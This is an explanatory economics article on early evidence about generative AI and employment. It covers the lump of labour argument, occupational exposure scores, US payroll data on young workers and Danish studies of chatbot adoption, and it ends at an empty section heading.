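# Early evidence on generative AI and employment, and what it means for the lump of labour debate

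## The lump of labour argument and the first measure of exposed jobs

The lump of labour fallacy is the mistaken assumption that the amount of work in an economy is fixed, so that existing workers must lose whatever work machines or newcomers do. Economists have long cited it when arguing against plans to shorten working hours, keep out immigrants or hold back machinery. The term came back into use with generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, which became widely known after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. People who fear that this software will destroy jobs often hear that they are repeating an old error. At first, both sides relied mostly on history and theory. Three studies have since added data: an estimate of which jobs language models could affect, an analysis of US payroll records, and a study of Danish workers and firms that took up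 chatbots.

David Schloss coined the name "theory of the Lump of Labour" in an 1891 article on why working men disliked piece work, according to *As Common as Ditchwater*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear. He was criticising workers who held back their output. *If There Is Any Such Thing*, by the blogger Sandwichman (2017), quotes his account of their belief that there is "a certain fixed amount of work to be done".

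The standard reply is that the total amount of work grows. The St. Louis Fed's *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) compares the economy to a pie whose size changes over time. A declining industry frees people to work in growing ones, and because human wants have no limit, there is always something else to make. Farming is the usual example. Food production employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, and the people who left farming found other work.

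That reply is sound but limited, because the argument about AI conflates three claims. The first is that the total amount of work is fixed. The second is that particular groups of workers will lose their work, whatever happens to the total. The third, and most radical, is that machines will also do the new work that growth creates. Some economists and technology investors still call the argument a fallacy, but that charge refutes only the first claim. A person can worry about translators or junior programmers without having any view about the total.

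Critics saw this gap early. Angry Bear's *Hoxie on “Fixed Group Demand Theory” (the “lump of labor”)* (2017) reprints a passage from Robert Hoxie's 1917 book on American trade unions. Hoxie granted that the economists were right about society as a whole over the long run, but objected that workers do not live in society as a whole. A translator whose clients switch to software, for example, gains nothing from a hiring boom in nursing without first retraining as a nurse. Economists who make the lump of labour charge also tend to assume what their opponents believe. In *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*, Walker describes how mainstream economists commonly respond to proposals to share out working hours by contending that such proposals assume a fixed amount of work.

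Economists have better terms for what machines do to work. Displacement is when machines take over tasks that people did, and reinstatement is when new tasks arise for people to do. In a supermarket, displacement happens when self-checkout tills take over much of the cashiers' scanning. Reinstatement happens when the same shop starts to sell online and needs people to collect customers' orders from the shelves. Whether the shop ends up with more staff or fewer depends on the size of each effect, and on how much more it sells if its prices fall.

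The two effects need not balance. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used industry data to estimate both. They attributed the slower employment growth of the preceding three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement (slower creation of new tasks), and slower productivity growth.

The most radical claim is that machines could also take the new jobs that growth creates. In the supermarket example, if a robot learns to fill the baskets, the shop's growth creates little work for people. Former farm workers moved into jobs that a tractor could not do, so their history is weak evidence about a technology that might be able to do the next job too. An economist can still answer that people would specialise in whatever machines do relatively worst, as long as there are not enough machines to do everything. That is a serious answer, but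 it leaves open what the work would pay.

### How the 2023 study scored jobs

Displacement happens task by task, so a list of tasks is a natural starting point. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) went through such a list for the whole US economy. The four authors worked at OpenAI, the research organisation OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The title is a pun meaning that generative pre-trained transformers, the language models behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies, like the steam engine and printing.

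They used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people in each occupation do. Their version lists 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations, along with 2,087 broader "detailed work activities", many of which recur across occupations. People rated all the activities and some of the tasks. The researchers rated the plainly physical activities, and annotators with experience reviewing OpenAI's models rated the rest. Separately, an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated every task.

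Each rater had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and access to a language model. The imagined model could handle about 2,000 words of text at a time and knew nothing of the past year unless the worker supplied it. The rater then chose a label:

- No exposure (E0): the model cannot halve the time that the task takes without loss of quality. Repairing faulty products after an inspection is E0, because it needs hands.
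- Direct exposure (E1): the model alone can cut the time by at least half at equal quality. Translating a text or summarising a document of moderate length would qualify.
- Exposure with added software (E2): the model alone falls short, but a developer could build software on top of it that would halve the time. Searching a company's own records is an example.

Equal quality meant that the recipient would not notice or care that a model had helped with the work. Raters had a separate label for tasks that needed image capabilities, but the researchers merged it into E2 for their analysis. They admitted that the 50% threshold was somewhat arbitrary, but chose it because annotators could apply it easily. They set it high because they guessed that actual time savings would be smaller than their estimates.

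To get from tasks to occupations, the authors took the share of an occupation's tasks with each label, usually counting its core tasks double, and combined the shares into a score:

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

The half weight accounts for the extra investment that added software requires. The measure β lies between a lower bound, E1 alone, and an upper bound, E1 + E2.

A hypothetical occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, four E2 and four E0. Counting E1 alone gives 2/10, or 0.2. β is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.4. Counting E2 in full gives 0.2 + 0.4, or 0.6. The table compares this occupation with the averages that Eloundou and colleagues reported, and with the share of workers or jobs that pass the halfway mark on each measure.

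| Measure | Invented occupation | Average occupation, rated by people | Average occupation, rated by GPT-4 | Half or more of tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 alone | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.8% of jobs (2024) |
| β = E1 + 0.5 × E2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 19% of workers (2023) |
| E1 + E2 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.55 | just over 46% of jobs (2024) |

The two most quoted numbers, both based on β, come from the 2023 preprint, which estimates that 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% are in occupations with at least half. The version of *GPTs are GPTs* that *Science* published in 2024 leads with the two bounds instead. About 1.8% of jobs have over half their tasks exposed to models with simple interfaces, which corresponds to E1 alone. With current and likely future software, the figure rises to just over 46%, which corresponds to E1 + E2. In the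 preprint, these figures were 3% and 49% of workers.

The same study can be cited for a figure of 2%, 19% or 46%, depending on how much weight a reader gives to software that mostly did not exist in 2023. The invented occupation has over half its tasks exposed on the widest measure and well under half on the other two. The phrase "half of their tasks" also obscures how β works. An occupation scores 0.5 even if a model alone could not halve the time of any of its tasks, as long as somebody could write software that would do so for all of them.

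Exposure rose with wages, which surprised people who expected automation to start with low-paid jobs. In occupations that take two to four years of preparation, usually with a bachelor's degree, 34.5% of workers had a β above one half, compared with none in occupations that take little or no preparation. Human raters placed survey researchers, writers and translators near the top, while dishwashers, stonemasons and roofers' helpers had no exposed tasks.

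### Why exposure is not job loss

An occupation's exposure score is the share of its tasks that a language model could speed up substantially. Eloundou and colleagues measured potential impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", so a high score does not show whether the model would help workers or replace them. For example, they labelled an allergist's prescribing of medication E2, but noted that a human must still make the final decision. They also made no prediction about how fast anyone would adopt the technology.

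The invented occupation's β of 0.4 is compatible with employers needing less labour, the same amount or more, depending on demand. Suppose that each of its ten tasks takes a tenth of the working week, and that models and added software halve the time each of the six exposed tasks takes. The same output then takes 70% of the old hours. If customers want no more of it than before, employers need 30% fewer hours. If lower costs bring in about 43% more orders, employers need the same hours as before, and if orders grow by more than that, they need extra staff.

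Reading that score as four jobs in ten lost therefore assumes a fixed amount of work, at least within the occupation. For some occupations, that assumption is nearly true. A firm that must file one set of annual accounts will still file only one if accountants become cheaper. Demand for software, however, may grow a lot as software becomes cheaper. How much demand grows when prices fall varies by occupation and can't be worked out from a list of tasks.

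The measure also ignores adoption. A task counts as E2 if it is easy to imagine software that would speed it up, whether or not anyone will build that software, pay for it or be allowed to use it. People and GPT-4 tended to have trouble classifying the tasks where adoption matters most, such as negotiations in which several parties would have to change their habits, and decisions for which law or custom expects a person's judgement.

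The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its labels. The annotators knew language models well but knew little about most of the occupations. They often rated an activity without knowing which job it belonged to, so "execute sales or other financial transactions" covered both a casino cashier handing over banknotes and an online merchant working entirely on a computer. Barbers were rated as fairly exposed because the scores took little account of how much each task matters to the job. More fundamentally, the paper questions whether occupations can be broken down entirely into tasks, and says that if this breakdown misrepresents how people actually work, the analysis would be largely invalid. The analysis also covers only one country.

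The agreement between raters was also weaker than it looks. People and GPT-4 agreed for 80.8% of tasks on whether a model alone could halve the time needed. But each answered yes for only about one task in seven, and they would have agreed on about 75% of tasks if they had answered yes that often at random. The correlation between their judgements was 0.22. For β it was 0.59, and the two sets of scores were closer when averaged over whole occupations.

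### What later studies can take from the scores

The scores are now dated. They record judgments by people and GPT-4 in 2023 about a model that could not look anything up, whereas ordinary chatbots now browse the web and work inside office software. Researchers still use them. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces how the numbers spread into policy papers, often without the original caveats, and insists that the 80% figure describes technical feasibility and is not a forecast. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, still uses β as its main measure of exposure to language models, and notes that it does not record anyone's use of AI.

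The headline totals depend heavily on the age of the scores and on choices unrelated to age. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used GPT-4's original ratings to recalculate the number of Americans in occupations that score above 0.5. They counted 5.5 million workers with no credit for E2, 36.2 million with the usual half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit. They call the weight on E2 a normative choice that no data can settle. This seems right, because the weight sets how much software that nobody has yet built should count today.

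Changing the rater also changes the totals. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) gave the same rubric and tasks to three newer models and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. Yin's summary for a general audience, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), reports that the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model. Even with a single model, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) found that changing only the setting that controls randomness in the model's answers changed more than a fifth of the labels.

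Studies of employment mainly need to know which occupations are more exposed than others, and the 2023 ratings are more reliable for that purpose than for headline claims. Mouchel and colleagues built a new index with current models, workplace data and records of actual AI use. Scores for individual jobs changed considerably, with court reporters falling from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rising from 0.53 to 0.86. But the overall ranking of occupations stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the new index and β. Counting only direct exposure lowered the correlation to 0.54.

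That favours the US payroll study, which sorts occupations by β, but the sorting is still open to doubt. Yin and colleagues found that replacing one model's ratings with another's could change a county-level estimate from negative and significant to positive and insignificant. The Danish study chose its occupations using E1, the less stable ranking, but it depends less on the scores because it then surveyed the workers about whether they used chatbots.

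## US payroll records and the shortfall of young workers in exposed jobs

Tracking employment in exposed jobs requires frequent records of who works where, in what occupation and at what age. Three economists at Stanford University obtained such records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms that together employ more than 26 million people. They first published their results in August 2025. The latest revision, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), follows employment up to June 2026. The title refers to the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas, because the authors suspect that AI may affect some workers well before others.

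The main sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021. Keeping the set of firms fixed prevents new ADP clients from being counted as job growth, but it leaves out start-ups and firms that closed. A smaller sample, used to check what was happening before ChatGPT, goes back to January 2018.

They sorted occupations into fifths by β, using GPT-4's ratings. The least exposed fifth includes dishwashers, plumbers and construction labourers, and the most exposed includes software developers and customer service representatives. Because the fifths divide occupations rather than workers, they hold very different numbers of people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the main charts every month, puts 38.3% of its sample in the most exposed fifth and 6.4% in the least exposed.

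About 30% of the records lack a job title. Where possible, the study fills the gap with the same worker's title from an earlier or later month. Employment of young workers (aged 22 to 25) in the most exposed fifth falls by 12% with the filled-in titles and by 8% without them.

### Working out the 19%

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. In the other three fifths it rose by about 10%. For every 100 young workers who held exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, and there would have been 110 if exposed jobs had grown as fast as the rest:

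0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

The shortfall is therefore 19%. About half of this gap is growth that exposed jobs missed out on, so the figure is not a count of people who lost their jobs. It can also exaggerate the loss to young people as a group, because anyone who takes a less exposed job instead of an exposed one lowers employment in one group of jobs and raises it in the other. Suppose that each kind of job employs 100 young people and ten switch from exposed to less exposed work. Everyone still has a job, but exposed jobs now employ 90 young people and less exposed jobs employ 110, which is a shortfall of 18%.

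In the ADP sample, young workers' gains in less exposed jobs did not fully offset their losses in the most exposed ones. For every 100 young workers employed in November 2022, 57 were in the two most exposed fifths of jobs. By June 2026 that number had fallen to about 51, while the number in other jobs had risen from 43 to about 47. Total employment of young workers fell by about 2%, while employment grew in every older age group.

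Young workers in exposed jobs are such a small group that a large fall in their employment barely changes the total. Young workers made up 7.4% of the Stanford lab's sample in November 2022, so those in the two most exposed fifths of occupations were about 4% of all workers. An 11% fall among that 4% takes less than half a percent off total employment, and the whole sample grew by about 6%. Even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% across all ages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no sign of economy-wide displacement.

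### Why the headline went from 13% to 16% to 19%

The estimates of 13%, 16% and 19% come from two different methods, so they can't be compared directly. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported a 13% relative decline for young workers in the most exposed jobs, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) raised it to 16% in a November revision. Both figures come from a regression that compares more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hits the whole firm, such as a bad year for sales. The 19% figure compares growth rates without that adjustment. By this newer measure, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

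When the authors applied their original rules for choosing firms to the new data, the estimate for the most exposed fifth fell to less than half its original size and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth held up. With looser rules, both estimates are significant, at roughly 7% and 11%. The authors attribute the change to better matching of job titles to occupations and to the filled-in titles. The headline estimate therefore rose partly because they changed what they measured, while the version with stricter controls became less certain over the same year.

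### Where the shortfall appears

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of jobs grew by about 10%, much like employment in other jobs. A smaller gap appears among people in their late twenties, but it depends on the sample. The difference between age groups is evidence against a general slump in software or customer service as the explanation, because a slump ought to hurt people of 40 as well. This evidence is not conclusive, since firms in a slump often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

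The shortfall of young workers in exposed jobs came mainly through hiring, where a gap opened between the most and least exposed jobs after 2022. Young workers' departures from their employers fell in both groups, and at least as much in the most exposed jobs. The person affected is therefore typically a graduate who never got a first job, and who won't appear in any count of layoffs.

The study also uses the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Anthropic's model Claude into automating use, where the user hands over a task, and complementary use, where the user works on it with the model. Among young workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automating use in their occupation (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average occupation). The gap was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close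 to zero for those over 40. Complementary use had no clear association with young workers' employment and a small positive one for workers over 40.

This is the study's best evidence that AI itself is involved, because it is hard to see why remote work or interest rates would particularly affect jobs in which people delegate tasks to a chatbot. But the index measures how people in general use Claude, and nobody knows how many of them work for the firms in the sample. A person who asks a chatbot to write a whole program may be a developer saving an hour, which is different from an employer deciding not to employ a developer.

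Growth in base salary differed little by age or exposure, and starting pay for young recruits showed no obvious relationship with exposure. If employers wanted fewer young workers, one would expect young workers' pay to fall eventually. But employers may be slow to change salaries, or they may be adjusting bonuses and shares instead, which the data don't include.

### Rival explanations

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, describes the results as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". Exposed occupations differ from other occupations in many ways besides exposure, and a lot happened to the US economy around 2022. One other possible explanation for the shortfall is that technology firms hired heavily in the pandemic and then cut back, but leaving out computer occupations barely changes the estimate, and leaving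 out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

To test other possible explanations, the paper adds controls to a regression that compares young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The table gives the difference in growth from November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points.

| Control added | Firms in the sample since 2018 | Firms in the sample since 2021 |
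|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 (not significant) |
| All three | −8.0 (not significant) | −5.1 (not significant) |

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that higher rates, rather than AI, hurt young workers. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They found that job advertisements in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell for the rest of the year. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI sold a version of ChatGPT for companies. It seems unlikely that employers reorganised so much work around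 a new and unreliable chatbot in six months.

A hiring freeze that affects all ages could look as if it targeted young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and it stops hiring for a year but dismisses nobody. The 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds age out of it and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them. Consistent with this account, advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

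On the best available measure, exposed occupations are less sensitive to interest rates than others (construction is very sensitive and hardly exposed), and controlling for that sensitivity barely changes the main estimate. The measure is imperfect because it comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in the rate at which workers aged out of each group. They also found a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree, where people start work younger.

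The timing argument has had more success. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the Stanford researchers accepted that with controls for each firm's overall employment, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier decline. But interest rates stopped rising and later fell, while the shortfall kept growing until mid-2026. Higher rates may well have started the decline, but they are a poor explanation for its last two years.

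Firms that moved to working from home may have come to prefer experienced staff, because new recruits who rarely meet colleagues are harder to train and supervise. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, Britain, Canada and Australia. Jobs exposed to AI are largely the same jobs that people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Taken separately, AI exposure and suitability for remote work each predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. By 2025, this fall was around 5 percentage points larger in occupations well above average on either measure than in those well below. When they included both measures in the same regression, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

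Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the ADP records and got the opposite result. When the regression included both AI exposure and remote work, the AI effect grew and the remote-work effect disappeared. They also found slower employment growth for young workers in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Lambert and Schindler used hiring records from online CVs and classified people as junior by their role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls and classified people by age. Because similar regressions on these two very large data sets gave opposite results, neither can rule out the other explanation.

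Controlling for education weakens the finding more than any other check. Adding the share of an occupation's workers who have a degree halves the estimate, from −0.18 to −0.09 as a proportion of employment. The remaining estimate is only marginally significant, and in the sample that starts in 2021 it is smaller and not significant. Among occupations in which more than 70% of workers are graduates, employment of young workers fell overall and differed little by exposure. The decline may therefore reflect a general problem in the market for young graduates. For example, the pandemic disrupted their education, and employers may have found them less well prepared.

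Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that controlling for degrees may remove part of the effect they want to measure, because language models are good at the sort of written knowledge that universities teach. They reasonably treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, but the payroll data don't show where in that range the true effect lies. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there are few similar jobs to compare. Better evidence for an AI effect comes from occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees. Among these, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed.

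*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each broad group of occupations. People in highly exposed occupations normally face a much lower risk than others. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and the risk in exposed occupations levelled off after the launch instead of rising faster. Once the researchers allowed exposed jobs to respond differently to interest rates, exposure to AI after the launch explained almost nothing more.

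Unemployment insurance claims are a weak test of the Stanford result, because graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. They found that the graduates of 2021 and 2022 were getting fewer of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had, and that this decline also began months before the launch. Recent graduates were also falling behind in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a problem beyond the exposed jobs and fits the education result.

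A return to normal after the pandemic could explain only part of the decline. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, because office work survived the lockdowns better. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level. The boom had unwound by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so a simple return to normal should have ended then. Critics are right that the slide began before then, but their explanation needs a cause that kept operating for more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Remote work, problems with graduates' education and AI could each be such a cause.

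### Do other US data show the same thing?

The ADP sample overrepresents large firms, manufacturing and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. In the ADP sample, young workers' employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, the gap was 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

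The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 points in ADP and 21 in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where ADP shows a gap of 7 points but exposed jobs grew faster in the survey, by about 25 points. Part of the difference may come from the Census Bureau's new immigration estimates, which changed the weight given to each person in the 2024 survey. Without weights, the survey's overall gap doubles to 4.7 points, which is still far below ADP's.

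The 19% figure should not be applied to all young Americans in exposed jobs, because the sectors where both sources find a large gap employ 34% of young workers in the ADP sample but only about 22% in the survey. Some of the missing jobs may also have moved to firms outside the sample. The large gap in white-collar services still looks real, though its cause remains open.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses government payroll records. These do not give occupations, so the paper groups workers by industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of these groups, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. As in the ADP data, the main reason was less hiring. Tucker estimates that up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025 may be due to monetary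 policy.

Tucker's result makes it unlikely that the whole pattern is a quirk of ADP's clients, but it doesn't identify the cause. In some of the estimates, trends shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic. Hiring also dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. That timing suggests AI played a role, but few firms were using the technology by then, and in the Stanford regressions with firm controls, the decline starts in 2024.

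Comparing places or firms by whether they use AI would be more informative than comparing occupations by how exposed they are to it. As a first step, Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped states by how much their workers use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in the states with the lightest use. But heavy-use states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms. ADP removes firms' names from its data, so the researchers could not tell which employers had adopted AI. Researchers in Denmark asked workers directly and linked the answers to their employers' records.

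## Danish records and the workers and firms that adopted chatbots

A law firm that bans chatbots gets the same exposure score as one that trains all its staff to use them. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured adoption instead. They asked Danish workers whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it, then linked the answers to tax-based records of pay and hours.

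They ran the survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024, each time inviting 115,000 people in 11 exposed occupations: accountants, customer support specialists, financial advisers, human resources staff, IT support specialists, journalists, legal professionals, marketing professionals, office clerks, software developers and teachers. The second round yielded around 25,000 complete responses from 7,000 workplaces. The records show each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. They also cover colleagues who did not take the survey, including any who have since left.

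Only about 22% of the people invited in 2024 are in the data. To check whether the rest might have answered differently, the researchers randomly varied the prize for taking part, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. The largest prize raised the response rate from about 20% to 23%, and people offered larger prizes gave much the same answers about chatbots. This is some evidence that the missing people would have answered similarly, but it is limited because the larger prizes drew in so few more people.

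Denmark is a reasonable place to look for effects like those in the US, because its employers can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones and its workers took up chatbots at a similar rate. By late 2024, 43% of workers in the 11 occupations had an employer that encouraged chatbot use, and 6% had one that banned it. Firms' age, size, productivity and ownership explained 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so researchers can compare similar firms that made different choices.

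### How difference-in-differences works

Chatbot users already earned more than their colleagues before chatbots existed, so comparing only 2024 pay would wrongly attribute that earlier gap to chatbots. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in one group with the change in another, which removes effects common to both. The figures below are invented.

| Invented example | Monthly pay, November 2022 | Monthly pay, December 2024 | Change |
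|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 42,000 kroner | 44,500 kroner | +2,500 |
| Non-users | 40,000 kroner | 42,000 kroner | +2,000 |
| Gap | 2,000 kroner | 2,500 kroner | +500 |

Users earn 2,500 kroner more than non-users at the end, but they already earned 2,000 more at the start, so the estimated effect is 500. Inflation and general pay rises drop out because both groups got them. The estimate is right only if users' pay would have grown by 2,000 kroner without chatbots, as non-users' pay did. If users were ambitious people whose pay was already growing faster than their colleagues', the estimate would wrongly attribute that faster growth to chatbots. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups' pay moved in parallel beforehand.

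In the Danish records, chatbot users whose employers encouraged use earned about 9% more than comparable non-users at workplaces without encouragement, and users without encouragement earned about 4% more. Both gaps predated ChatGPT's release. Users' pay had also been growing slightly faster than non-users', which the main estimates account for.

### What stayed the same and what changed

Humlum and Vestergaard found precise nulls, meaning estimates near zero with margins of error narrow enough to rule out all but small effects. For workers who used chatbots, they ruled out average effects on earnings larger than 2% and found no change in hours or hourly wages. The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), had put the earnings limit at 1%, using records through June 2024.

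Pay was equally flat among daily users, people who had started by 2023, and people who said they saved more than an hour on days they used a chatbot. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect, although the margins of error for individual occupations are wide.

On average, users reported saving about 3% of their working hours. If employers had passed all of that on as higher pay, the study would probably have detected it. But the 2025 version estimated from workers' own reports that only 3% to 7% of the time saved turned into higher earnings. That would be a pay rise of 0.1% to 0.2%, far too small to detect in these data. The result is therefore good evidence against large effects on pay, but little evidence about whether workers get a small share of the gains.

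The researchers then compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that did not. Total employment changed similarly at both, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than 2%. Wage bills, hiring and departures did not diverge either. People who already worked at the encouraging workplaces before ChatGPT's release also kept their hours, whether they stayed or moved to another employer.

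Chatbots did change the content of the work. About 8% of users took on entirely new tasks because of chatbots where employers did nothing to promote the tools, and about 17% did where employers encouraged their use. Software developers wrote prompts for generating code, for example, and legal professionals drew up rules on using AI. Even among teachers who did not use chatbots, 10% reported extra work, mostly in dealing with their students' use of AI.

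These tasks are a form of reinstatement, but they did not add to total hours. They seem to have filled the time that chatbots freed. Of the users who saved time, 85% put some of it into other tasks, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks or more leisure.

Users also changed occupation more often. By December 2024, they were working about 4% of a full-time job more in their latest occupation than non-users were, equivalent to four more users in every hundred having moved into a new full-time occupation since ChatGPT's release. A stricter estimate that allows for earlier trends is a little over 1% for users in general and about 4% for daily users. The most common moves were into IT support and, to a lesser extent, office work, where newcomers need no licence and can often choose their own tools.

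Earnings of the users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. This doesn't show that chatbots raised their earnings, because the comparison group is everyone who had a job at both dates. Most of them presumably stayed where they were, and people often change jobs to earn more. It is also unclear whether the switch or the chatbot use came first, since somebody new to an occupation has more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

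The paper's new title reflects a change in emphasis more than in results. In 2025 the authors wrote that their findings "challenge narratives of imminent labor market transformation". In 2026 they described a transformation already under way inside workplaces that had yet to reach pay or hours, though the first version had reported new tasks too. The Danish records support the description of what had happened by the end of 2024, but the suggestion that larger effects come later is based on comparisons with earlier technologies such as computers.

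### Young workers at workplaces that encouraged chatbots

The first version of Humlum and Vestergaard's paper came out three months before the Stanford payroll study. In the revision, they looked for the same pattern in Denmark and found it. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in most of the 11 occupations, including software development, law and marketing. Young workers made up about 8% of employment in these occupations in October 2022, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points by December 2024.

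If employers were replacing young people with chatbots, the share of young workers ought to have fallen further at workplaces that encouraged their use. It did not. The estimates rule out an additional fall of more than a third of a percentage point. Because about 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, the largest contribution that such falls could have made to the overall decline is:

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

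The authors call this small, though it is nearly a quarter of the 0.6-point decline. The test therefore rules out encouragement as the main cause, but not as a minor one. In a workplace where 8% of staff are young, a third of a point is about 4% of the young workers.

The Danish study is still the most direct test of the explanation many people drew from the US figures, and the results went against it. The study's main weakness is that the data end in 2024, the year the US decline first becomes statistically significant in the stricter Stanford estimates.

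### Objections to comparing adopters with non-adopters

Adopters are not a random group. A firm that expects to grow may also be keen on new tools, and its growth could hide the jobs that chatbots replaced. Humlum and Vestergaard report that employment at the two groups of workplaces followed similar paths before ChatGPT. Their results on pay also hold when they rely only on differences in chatbot use that come from employers' policies. These checks make the problem less likely, but a firm's prospects could still have changed at the same time as its policy on chatbots.

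About 40% of workers in the comparison group, whose employers offered no encouragement, training or chatbot of their own, had also used a chatbot at work. Encouragement alone raised that figure to 76%, so comparing the two kinds of workplace measures the effect of roughly 35 extra users per hundred workers. If employment fell in proportion to the number of users, a limit of 2% on the difference in employment between them would still allow a fall of almost 6% at a workplace that went from no users to all. The best evidence against such a fall is that employment also did not fall at workplaces with encouragement, training and a company chatbot, where 93% of workers had used the tools.

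Anticipation is harder to account for. Managers who expect AI to do junior work within a few years may stop hiring graduates now, whether or not their staff use chatbots yet. Hiring would then fall at both kinds of workplace, and the comparison would show no effect even though expectations about AI had caused the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest such hiring freezes, along with the state of the economy, as possible reasons for the fall in young workers' jobs.

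Effects can also spread from adopters to everyone else. If competition from adopters forced other firms to shrink as much as the adopters did, the estimated effect would be zero despite the lost jobs. The authors offer three pieces of evidence against large spillovers:

- The 11 occupations kept a steady share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark.
- In their model of the labour market, adopters affect other firms and workers only when their own pay or employment changes, and neither did.
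- Of the workers who had never used a chatbot, 99.5% said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

This evidence is more convincing for established workers than for young ones. A drop of 0.6 points in a group that makes up 8% of these occupations hardly affects the occupations' share of the whole economy. The survey covered only people employed in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so it excluded graduates who had failed to find such a job.

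The records also end too early to cover the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. The authors' model assumes that a chatbot adds to output only when a worker prompts it. This fairly described most office use in 2024, but it doesn't cover the choice employers now face between hiring a junior developer and running several agents.

### A later study of Danish firms

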